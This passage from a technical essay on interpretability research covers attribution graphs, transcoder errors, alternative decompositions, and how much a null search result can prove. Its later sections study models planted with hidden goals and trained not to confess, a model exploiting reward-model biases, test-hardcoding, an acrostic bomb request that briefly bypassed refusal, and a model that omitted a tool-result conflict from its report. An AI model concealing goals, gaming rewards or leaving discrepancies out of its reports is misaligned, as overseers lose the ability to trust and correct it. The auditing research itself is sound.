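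The graph for the Batkin prompt contains "can't answer" features that promote the apology. Features that respond to almost any question to the assistant activate these "can't answer" features, so not answering appears to be the default. On the Jordan prompt, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, making them weaker or fully inactive.

As a simplified example, suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives +3 from the question's format. For Batkin, its activation is 3. For Jordan, a "known answer" feature adds −2.5, which lowers the preactivation to 0.5. This is below the threshold, so the activation is 0. All the feature's outgoing edges are then 0, and the graph drops both the feature and the inhibition that kept it inactive. There is no transcoder error, and both scores could equal 1. Yet without the "known answer" feature, the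 model might apologize instead of saying "Basketball."

Comparing the two prompts reveals the missing feature. The researchers looked for features active on at least one prompt and examined what fed into those features on both. They then tested the mechanism in the original model. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most effects required strong interventions, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

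The same mechanism may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognized his name. When the researchers strongly inhibited those features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

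A contrasting prompt reveals only the features that differ between the two prompts, and someone has to think of the right contrast. Checking every inactive feature is impractical because nearly all of the millions of features in Haiku's transcoder are inactive on any given token. One proposal is to search for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed. Li's margin graph for autoencoders may offer a way to do this without running every intervention.

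### A refusal that came late

Frozen attention and missing inactive features can both obscure a single behavior. Anthropic's researchers studied a prompt that asked how to make a bomb but hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. Haiku spelled out the word and started to comply, but began its second sentence with "However" and refused.

The graphs for the first few words of Haiku's reply showed mostly copying and grammar, and could not show why it had not refused at once, because the relevant features were hardly active. The researchers compared the prompt with a direct version of the request and found two features related to harmful requests. On the original prompt, these reached only about 30 and 10 percent of their maximum activation on the direct version. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the topic with the request for instructions. Strongly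 activating a feature for that combination could make Haiku refuse immediately, but only when they let the attention patterns change in response.

Attention also affected the result of a second test. Features for the start of a new sentence promoted "However," so the researchers set those features to zero. With attention frozen, Haiku mostly skipped "However" and refused directly, but when attention could change in response, it continued to comply. An analyst who ran only the frozen version would have concluded that these features affect only the wording of the refusal, when they also help determine whether Haiku refuses.

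### Checks before treating a high score as a full account

- If the graph's main explanation is that the model copied something from the prompt, find out which heads did the copying and which pairs of features made them attend there.
- Run the important interventions with attention frozen and again with attention free. A different result means that the graph leaves out part of the mechanism.
- Compare the attention scores of the competing positions, and add up the terms that contain an error.
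- Build a graph for a similar prompt with a different answer. Add the features that are active on only one of the prompts, and check whether different heads carry the same edge.
- If the question is why the model did not do something, look for relevant features that are weakly active or just below their thresholds.
- Note how the graph treats attention. A score of 0.8 means something different with frozen attention than with Lorsa units that have their own error, and a score for a retrained sparse model applies to that model.

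## Choosing a different decomposition

Transcoders are one way to divide a model into parts, and error nodes hold whatever the transcoders miss. Some other ways produce no error nodes but still leave part of the computation unexplained, for example in neurons with no clear meaning or in a second model that nobody has analyzed.

### The original model's own neurons

Graphs made of the original model's neurons have no reconstruction error, but the usual objection to them is that too many neurons take part in any behavior. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller circuits than earlier work, after two changes. The first was to use the values inside the MLP, just after its nonlinear function, instead of the values the MLP writes to the residual stream. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The function acts on each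 of these inner values separately, which probably encourages the model to give them distinct roles. The second change was to use the RelP attribution method, which freezes attention patterns, normalization divisors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function. RelP needs one backward pass, while the team's older method needed ten.

A circuit of around 200 neurons was enough to match verbs to subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. The original model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form when all the other neurons were held at their average values, and lost nearly all of it when only those 200 were held at theirs.

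Small circuits can still be hard to read. On the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons passed the threshold for influence on the output. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Adjusting just one neuron, which responds to "is" in phrases about state capitals, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

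This explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons. The diagram doesn't show them as an error node, but a reader knows as little about them as about an error node. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, which is partly why they developed ADAG's automatic grouping.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found many "neuron features," which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. In one transcoder, two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, these made up only 9 percent of the features but 64 percent of the feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers. In attribution graphs, they accounted for roughly 40 percent or more of the nodes in the last third of the layers.

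The remaining features contribute little to matching how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the Jacobian of the whole transcoder scored about 0.3 against the MLP's. The neuron features alone scored about the same, while the remaining features together scored about 0.05. A path through the remaining features is therefore weaker evidence about the original model until someone tests it by intervention.

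Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each had a million features, with 64 active at a time, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. Nearly half of the matched features were neuron features. A feature that appears only with some starting values is a poor candidate for a unit of the original model.

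This result depends on the type of transcoder. For a pair of JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features each, about 67,000 features recurred, but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 therefore recurred without matching any single neuron, and nobody has yet explained them. Anthropic's transcoders also use JumpReLU, so dismissing all their non-neuron features as arbitrary would be premature.

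Neurons can also form a replacement model. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and multiplied the output by a trained matrix. The resulting model had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but a higher reconstruction error. They infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not matter for the model's behavior. The comparison probably favors the neurons, however, because the matrix was trained partly to match the original model's predictions and the transcoders were not. Neuron graphs also had lower replacement scores than graphs from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders at practical levels of sparsity.

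Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security," the researchers selected the unit that best distinguished the phrase from its words appearing separately. They then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit. It did for 75.6 percent of phrases with a Gemma 3 4B transcoder and for almost none with the model's neurons. The advantage varies with training, since a standard TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B reached only 2.6 percent.

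Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red," three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer. Each transcoder feature combined two to four neurons, and some features responded specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents such features as units.

### Splitting the weights

A transcoder approximates an MLP with a different kind of network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a method that splits the model's own weights instead, writing each weight matrix as

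$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a subcomponent that reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to one direction, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is what the subcomponents leave out. By definition, the subcomponents and $\Delta$ sum exactly to the original weight matrix, just as a transcoder's output and its error sum exactly to the original MLP output. Unlike the transcoder's error, $\Delta$ is a fixed set of weights, so researchers do not have to measure it again for each prompt. The subcomponents are also trained to make $\Delta$ unnecessary.

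Most of the unexplained computation then lies in subcomponents that the method leaves out on a given input. A separate network predicts which subcomponents the model needs at each token. During training, the output has to stay nearly the same when the other subcomponents are partly or wholly removed, in any combination. Some of these combinations are sampled at random, and others are found by searching for those that change the output most.

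Removing all the supposedly unnecessary parts together would be too weak a test. A decomposition could contain one component for each training example and reproduce every training output using only the matching component, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. The stricter requirement, that the output also hold when only some of the unnecessary parts are removed, rules this out because the components left on would ruin the output.

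The researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, 205 of about 10,000 subcomponents in use were necessary at each token. Removing only $\Delta$ raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as necessary raised it to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The search for damaging removals found ones that produced a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320 steps, so removing some combinations of "unnecessary" subcomponents still changes the model's output greatly. The researchers want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because a thorough search can also exploit random interference between unused subcomponents.

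The method has some advantages over transcoders. It covers attention, and a subcomponent can span several heads. It used about the same number of subcomponents when given eight times as many, while transcoders used roughly as many features as they were given. With the usual training objectives, the method also predicted better than transcoders for the same number of active units, but not when the objectives were matched.

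Even so, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that its attribution graphs are not computational graphs. Nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph without the original model. An edge records how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input, but not the function that connects them. Suppose A is 3, C is 2 and B is A × C. A small increase in A raises B by twice as much, just as it would if B were 2 × A, so an edge from A to B calculated from the slope is the same under both rules. But if C falls to 0 while A stays at 3, B becomes 0 under the first rule and stays at 6 under the second.

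A transcoder graph comes closer to a calculation, but it still relies on attention patterns and errors recorded from the original model.

### Training a model to be readable

Another approach is to train a new model whose connections are easier to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting most of a model's weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

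They trained the models on Python code, then pruned them to look for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The pruning procedure learned which nodes to keep and held the rest at their average values. At the same task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted Python code equally well overall.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative activation for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

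Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. If this account is correct, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, which is better evidence for the account than the circuit's performance on the task used to find it.

Sparsity may need to be present during training to have this effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from already trained vision models made their circuits larger on average. The measured increase depended on how the researchers disabled the nodes outside the circuit. In one model with 90 percent of its weights removed, the circuits' share of all nodes rose by 1.46 percentage points when the researchers replaced the outside nodes' values with averages. When they used values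 from images of other classes instead, the increase was only 0.18 points and indistinguishable from zero.

Pruning can also produce a circuit that the model does not use. In a replication on small models trained on simple stories, sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as expected. But pruning also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task. The circuit predicted "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one with over 95 percent accuracy. The real task of predicting "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. In one pronoun circuit, the attention head attended equally to every token, although in the full model it attended mainly to the name.

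A more serious problem was that many of the pruned circuits failed almost completely on new prompts that used two names of the same gender. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. The pruning prompts always used one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on the same-gender prompts, so it cannot have relied on the same shortcut.

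One likely reason is that the effects of removing different nodes can cancel. Suppose the full model prefers the right answer by a margin of 2 logits. Removing node A lowers the margin to −3, and removing node B raises it to 7. Removing both leaves it at 2, so a pruning procedure can discard both even though each has a large effect. Removing random subsets of the discarded nodes would expose this, which is why parameter decomposition uses partial and varied removals.

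These results are stronger evidence against the pruning procedure than against sparse training. The replication mostly set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values, which may give circuits that are more faithful but have more nodes. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is an imperfect test. The same concern applies to the neuron circuits, which were tested by averaging everything outside the circuit. It is probably less severe there because the neurons were chosen by attribution scores rather than by a search for the smallest circuit that performs the task.

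Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on when to end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. Any errors in the translation also lead to errors in the resulting explanation of the ordinary model.

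### Modeling only the difference between two models

Researchers who want to know what fine-tuning changed may not need to explain the whole model. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied models further trained to write long chains of reasoning. At each layer, they kept the base model's MLP and added a transcoder that learned only the difference from the fine-tuned MLP:

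$$\text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x)$$

The difference between the base and fine-tuned MLPs was much easier to model than a full MLP. The adapters had between 0.1 and 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. With the densest adapter, a 7-billion-parameter model's top token differed from the fine-tuned model's on 9.2 percent of tokens. The rate was 28.5 percent with the base MLPs and no adapter, and 8.5 percent when those MLPs were fine-tuned directly.

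Hu and colleagues used an adapter to study why the model often writes "Wait" after reaching an answer. In one graph, the model had correctly found that two numbers add up to 70. The main contributors to "Wait" were features that promote hesitation words and features active on the prompt's formatting. The answer "70" did not contribute meaningfully, and there was no adapter feature for checking it. Removing all features of these two types, about 2.5 percent of the total, cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. It also roughly halved response length, without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the features in the fine-tuned model itself also shortened responses, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy.

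The model may still check its answer when it hesitates, even though no checking features were found. The base model's MLPs might do the checking, and the adapter does not explain their computation. The adapter also does not explain changes that fine-tuning made to attention.

### Comparing the options

The best decomposition depends on the question. An adapter suits questions about fine-tuning. Neurons need no training, so researchers can easily use them to check a transcoder graph. If an important path appears only in the transcoder graph and its features match no neurons, researchers should test that path in the original model before relying on it.

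| Unit | Source of error or unexplained part | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder feature | Output that the transcoder misses | Training a large dictionary | It can give the right output by different steps |
| Neuron | Unclear neurons and those outside the circuit | No training, but often hundreds of neurons to interpret | One neuron can mix several meanings |
| Weight subcomponent | $\Delta$ and parts marked as unnecessary | Training that includes repeated searches for damaging removals | Removing some "unnecessary" parts ruins the output |
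| Node in a weight-sparse model | Pruned nodes, plus translation errors if bridges are used | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary model | The pruned circuit can work differently from the full model |
| Adapter feature | The base model, changes to attention and the adapter's own errors | Training an adapter for each pair of models | It cannot show what the base model contributes |

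## What a graph can say is present and what it can say is absent

Researchers can trace one path and confirm it with an intervention to show that a mechanism helped produce an answer. To show that the mechanism played no part, they have to account for everything in the model that could have implemented it. Transcoder errors, frozen attention and inactive features therefore weaken claims of absence much more than claims of presence.

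The swap that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" would be good evidence of a Texas step even if error nodes supplied half of the answer's input. But if the graph had shown no direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin," Haiku could still have had a memorized link between them, either in the errors or spread over weak features that pruning removed.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes a standard of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, makes this asymmetry a rule. A positive result must pass a specificity control, the edit and its control must be comparable in size, and the edit must isolate the property that the claim names. A negative result supports only "not established," because it covers one intervention at one site and strength, with one measure of the effect.

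### Small errors and close decisions

A small share of error can decide the output, which makes it especially risky to claim that something is absent from the model's computation. Suppose refusal beats compliance by 0.4 logits and an error node contributes 0.5 toward refusal. Without the error, compliance would lead by 0.1, even if features supplied 95 percent of the input to the two logits. Information about the user's age, for example, could be in that error, so the 95 percent figure would not justify concluding that the model had not used it.

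Whether the error nodes could have reversed a decision depends on how large their contributions are relative to its margin. If refusal led by 4 logits and the absolute values of all the error contributions summed to 0.5, the error nodes could not have reversed the answer. This conclusion holds only if the sum includes errors that act through later features, and if the attention patterns and the set of active features are held fixed. Even then, the errors could contain a consideration that pushed toward refusal but was not needed for it.

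### What a search that finds nothing is worth

How much a search should change our minds depends on how often it finds a mechanism that is there and how often it reports one that is not. Suppose 10 percent of models have some dangerous mechanism. A search finds it in 60 percent of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5 percent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, we would expect:

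| | Mechanism present | Mechanism absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search reports it | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Search finds nothing | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Finding the mechanism raises the probability that it is present from 10 percent to 60/105, or about 57 percent. Finding nothing roughly halves the original probability, to 40/895, or about 4.5 percent.

Making a find more informative takes different work from making a null result more informative. If careful interventions cut false reports from 5 percent to 1 percent, the probability would be 87 percent after a find but still 4.3 percent after a null result. A null result becomes more informative when the search misses less. At the original rate of false reports, a null result would lower the probability to 0.6 percent if the detection rate were 95 percent, but only to about 8 percent if it were 25 percent.

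A second search helps if it can find the mechanism in models where the first search missed it. Two independent searches with the original rates would both miss the mechanism in 16 of the 100 models that have it, which lowers the probability that the mechanism is present after two negative results to 1.9 percent. If the second search uses the same transcoder, it may miss the mechanism in the same 40 models as the first and add almost no evidence.

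Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that failing to find a problem using their graphs would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed it.

### Measuring detection rates on planted mechanisms

The 60 percent in the example is invented. To measure a real detection rate, researchers need models they know contain the mechanism, so they usually have to put it there themselves.

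In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model with the help of various tools and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The agent's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3 percent for models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2 percent for models that had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training.

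Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases but provided little benefit overall. For one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Sometimes the agent failed to use what they revealed, so a detection rate depends on the investigator as well as the tool. On a model that cheated on programming tests by hardcoding the answers, the autoencoder surfaced features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions.

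These figures can't simply replace the invented ones. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test attribution graphs. All 56 of their models had a planted behavior, so they did not measure how often the agent would report one in a clean model. They also warn that a behavior planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that emerges diffusely. The measured rates would then be too optimistic for the cases people worry about most.

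Planting a behavior also leaves the underlying circuit unknown. To create models with known circuits, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained small transformers to compute their answers by a chosen algorithm, while preventing the parts outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. Tests on these models can show whether a method misses a part that matters or includes one that doesn't. However, the models are far simpler than the ones whose safety is in question.

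### A planted goal that a graph revealed

Lindsey and colleagues applied attribution graphs to a model that other researchers had given a hidden goal. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases and to avoid revealing that it did.

One feature represented reward-model biases. It was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, but on only 1 of the same 100 prompts without that formatting. The exception asked for a poem, which relates to one of the biases.

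Activity on every conversation doesn't establish that the model uses the feature, so the researchers traced three biased responses and suppressed the bias-related features in each:

- According to the documents, reward models like poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. The model had never practiced this bias, but it usually added such a verse. Suppressing the features reduced the probability from about 48 to 12 percent.
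- After a list of law schools, 42 percent of 50 sampled continuations mentioned calling 9-1-1 and 56 percent encouraged voting. With the features suppressed, these fell to 6 and 0 percent.
- Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate." The path from the bias features was weak, and features for recipes in general contributed more. Suppressing the bias features nevertheless changed the answer to "vegetables."

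These claims of presence are well supported because the effects appeared in the model's own output, in the predicted direction, on three quite different subjects. Errors elsewhere in the graphs could mean that there are other causes too, but they could not invalidate this evidence. Suppressing unrelated features by the same amount would be a useful control.

In the soup example, the bias features took part in the answer but may not have been necessary for it. The model seems to have learned to suggest chocolate in recipes partly as a fixed habit, separate from its general tendency to please reward models. The intervention pushed the bias features below zero, which is stronger than removing them, so it doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without them.

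### The same goal, missed by other tools

The researchers had an advantage in this case because they trained their transcoder on text that included the invented documents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder trained only on generic text to investigate a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same kind of hidden goal. The autoencoder revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. An auditor who relied on it could have wrongly concluded that the model had several odd habits and no common motive.

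Their main tool was a natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. When the autoencoder was trained on activations from just before the middle of the network, its descriptions mentioned reward-model biases, even though its training text also lacked the invented documents. When it was trained on activations from two thirds of the way through, its descriptions mentioned specific biases but not the general idea. Concluding from the later layer that the general idea was absent would also have been wrong, which we know only because the goal was planted.

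### An ignored tool result

The next case comes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user but also told it to report results accurately.

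Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder suggested that Opus had computed 491 in advance and attended to that answer instead of the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with attribution graphs. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus was processing the problem, before the tool ran. When Opus wrote its answer, it attended to an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output, but more strongly to the "ends with 91" features.

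Two methods with different weaknesses support the presence claim that a precomputed answer contributed to the reported one. The remaining test is to intervene in Opus itself. If suppressing the "ends with 91" features over the original problem made Opus report 492, the claim would be about as well supported as the one about Texas.

The researchers also interpreted the descriptions' references to deception and incorrectness as Opus registering the discrepancy "rather than planning to deceive," because these references appeared only at the token where Opus gave its answer. That Opus was not planning to deceive is a claim about absence, which needs different support from a claim about presence.

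The best argument that there was no plan is that the tool detected references to deception at the answer, so it could detect the idea in this conversation. A plan should have appeared earlier, but none did. The precomputed answer also explains the number, which was correct, without a plan.

But detecting deception at one token doesn't guarantee detecting it at others. In another test in the same study, Opus wrote that it suspected an evaluation, but the descriptions did not include this suspicion, even at neighboring tokens. The graph doesn't help either, because it explains why Opus wrote 491 instead of 492, while any deception would consist of leaving out the conflict. We can therefore say that we found no sign of a plan to deceive, but not that there was no plan. Šekrst and Geld warn that regulators may treat the lack of such an explanation as exoneration.

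### A memory circuit missing from a small model

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models handle a memory that persists between conversations. Software called mem0 has the model perform three operations. The Write operation extracts facts from a conversation, Manage decides whether to add, update, delete or ignore them, and Read answers questions from the stored facts.

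They traced 200 graphs per operation for each model and removed the ten most important features. The table compares the resulting change in the probability of the model's preferred token with the change from removing random active features in the same layers.

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
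| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In the smallest Qwen-3 model, the effects for Write and Read were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mao and colleagues considered whether a poor transcoder explained this. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on 98.7 percent of prompts, averaged over the three operations with 50 prompts each, and they took this as "ruling out decomposition quality."

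The inference fails because different steps can produce the same outputs, as the toy networks showed. If the test included the error terms, the outputs were also certain to match, because those terms are defined to make up any difference.

There is direct evidence that the model used another mechanism. The researchers traced only prompts on which it had performed the operation correctly, so something must have produced those results. In a separate experiment, they set the Write and Read features to zero while running the whole memory system. The smallest model's recall of facts fell only from 54.0 to 53.6 percent, whereas the 8B model's fell from 90 to 24 percent.

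Attention is an obvious candidate, since both operations involve copying words from the prompt and the graphs held attention patterns fixed. Another candidate is a mechanism spread over more than ten features. Removing 100 features instead of ten from the 8B model raised the effect on Write from 0.224 to 0.358, and in the smallest model the features were scattered across ten layers. The result also depended on the format, since Write had a sizeable effect even at 0.6B with A-MEM, a different memory system that asks for keywords and tags instead of sentences.

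The study's claim is better supported in its main text, which defines "no detectable signal" as no detectable contribution within the traced MLP pathway. The same procedure detected Manage in the same small model, so it could work at that size, and the order recurred in Gemma-3. These results support the conclusion that, at small sizes, a few MLP features matter much more for Manage than for Write or Read under mem0, but they don't support the claim that small models lack circuits for extracting facts.

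### Looking for plans in small models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested whether Qwen-3 models choose a later word in advance and adapt the earlier words to it. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is," where a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a." The 14B model usually succeeded. The two smallest models, 0.6B and 1.7B, always chose "a" and seldom had any active features for the later word.

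The strongest defense of the finding that the small models lack planning features is that it rests on more than the transcoders. The small models also failed at the task, so the transcoders could not have missed features behind successful planning. The same search found planning features in larger models, and amplifying them made "an" more likely. But the small models' failure rules out only a plan strong enough to determine the article. The 4B and 8B models also often failed, even though they had planning features, because those features were too few or too weak to overcome the preference for "a."

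The negative result on rhyming couplets is less secure. The researchers suppressed features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and activated features for another. The larger models often switched to the new rhyme, but the wording of the second line did not make that rhyme any easier to reach, so the researchers concluded that the models did little planning backward from the rhyme. But their rule for identifying rhyme features had "only moderate recall," so some representations of the old rhyme may have remained and continued to shape the line.

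In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behavior without transcoders. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. This changes everything that distinguishes the two sets of lines on average, whether or not a transcoder has a feature for it. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and redirected the rhyme in all of them, though less reliably in the models that were worst at rhyming.

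The test for backward planning took the second line, deleted its last word and removed the first line from the prompt. If the rest of the second line was written to set up the rhyme, the model should still tend to choose a rhyming word. Every model did so more often than chance, and lines written under the intervention led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. In a separate task, steering toward a different answer also changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models.

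Both studies found that planning grows stronger with model size, and they disagree only about whether small models plan weakly or hardly at all. The couplet test in *Latent Planning* kept the first line in the prompt and the intervention switched on, either of which could hide a modest effect of the second line's wording. Maar and colleagues used the layer and position where steering worked best, which favors a positive result. Even so, the transcoder study's null result for small models can't outweigh a positive result from a method that depends on fewer assumptions.

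How the plan travels through the network may also matter. Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads in Gemma2 9B carried much of the plan. In four couplets, changing only those heads' outputs reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect. In an attribution graph with frozen attention, such heads appear only as part of the edges between features.

Lindsey and colleagues were more cautious about a similar gap. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied with Haiku. For the other half, they allowed that either Haiku had not planned or their transcoder had lacked the features.

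### When an absence claim is reasonable

An absence claim should specify what is absent, on which prompts and in which parts of the model. When Haiku claimed to have used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423, Lindsey and colleagues saw no calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was probably guessing, though it might have been doing something they couldn't see, such as favoring certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1. Their graph can support the claim that no arithmetic is visible in the MLP features.

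To support a claim that a mechanism is absent, the search should also have a measured detection rate for that kind of mechanism, at a similar strength and in models similar to the one under study. The unexplained part of the computation, including how attention patterns formed, should be too small to have changed the answer. A second method, with different limitations, should give the same result. If the model can still do the task after researchers remove everything they found, they should keep looking. Meeting these conditions supports a claim about the tested prompts, but extending the claim to untested inputs requires a further argument.

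In the tool-result case, researchers could train copies of Opus to notice such conflicts and deliberately hide them, then examine the tokens before the answer in the same way. If the descriptions mentioned deception in 95 of 100 planted cases and never in the original, it would be reasonable to conclude that Opus had no plan to deceive in that conversation. If they mentioned it in only 30 of 100, its absence from the original's descriptions would be very weak evidence that there was no such plan.

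## From tested prompts to unseen inputs

An attribution graph is built from one run of the original model on one prompt. It contains the features that were active in that run, the connections through the recorded attention patterns, and the measured errors. In their joint report, Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. For example, a graph that can show how a model computed 57 + 39 does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers.

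A program trace lists the steps a program took on one input. If the program treats negative numbers differently, a trace for a positive number will not show this. Similarly, a graph for 57 + 39 might include a feature for adding a number ending in 7 to one ending in 9. Any feature for adding 4 and 8 would be inactive and therefore missing, so we could not learn from the graph whether the model handles that case the same way.

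Researchers can support a wider claim by checking every input in a small domain, studying weights that are the same on all prompts, testing a sample of prompts, or trying to prove a bound on the error. Lindsey and colleagues note that discoveries like the trigonometric structure of addition often come from studying many related prompts together. Attribution graphs of addition do not seem to recover that structure, and how to merge graphs from several prompts is an open question.

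### Checking every input

There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so every problem can be checked. Ameisen and colleagues ran them all through Claude 3.5 Haiku in the form "calc: a+b=", which is how they caught the labeling errors described earlier. For these problems, a plot of a feature's activity at the equals sign against the two numbers shows every case in which the feature is active.

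Haiku answered every problem correctly. Its features fall into a few types. Some detect one of the two numbers, exactly or approximately. The lookup-table features combine the outputs of these features and pass the results to features that represent properties of the sum. Almost no features represent the full answer before the last layers. The 18-layer model, which answered 98.6 percent of the problems correctly, has similar but less precise features.

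The plots are much better evidence about addition than any single graph, but they cover only one way of writing the problem, which excludes "What is thirty-six plus fifty-nine?" They also show when a feature is active, but not whether the original model uses it. Interventions can show that, but those in *Circuit Tracing* centered on 36 + 59.

Few other domains are small enough for this approach. Three-digit numbers already give about a million problems, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token prompts. For a subject like refusal, nobody can even list the inputs that belong to the domain.

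### Weights that do not depend on the prompt

A transcoder's encoder and decoder vectors are the same on every prompt, so researchers can calculate some connections between features without running the model. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer, the virtual weight is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum covers the layers that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads its input, and the angle brackets stand for a dot product. Multiplying $V_{st}$ by the activation of $s$ gives the part of the edge that travels directly through the residual stream. The part that travels through attention heads still depends on the prompt.

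Virtual weights worked well for addition. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems, most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. The researchers also had some success with refusal, where the features feeding into a "harmful requests" feature represented specific kinds of harm.

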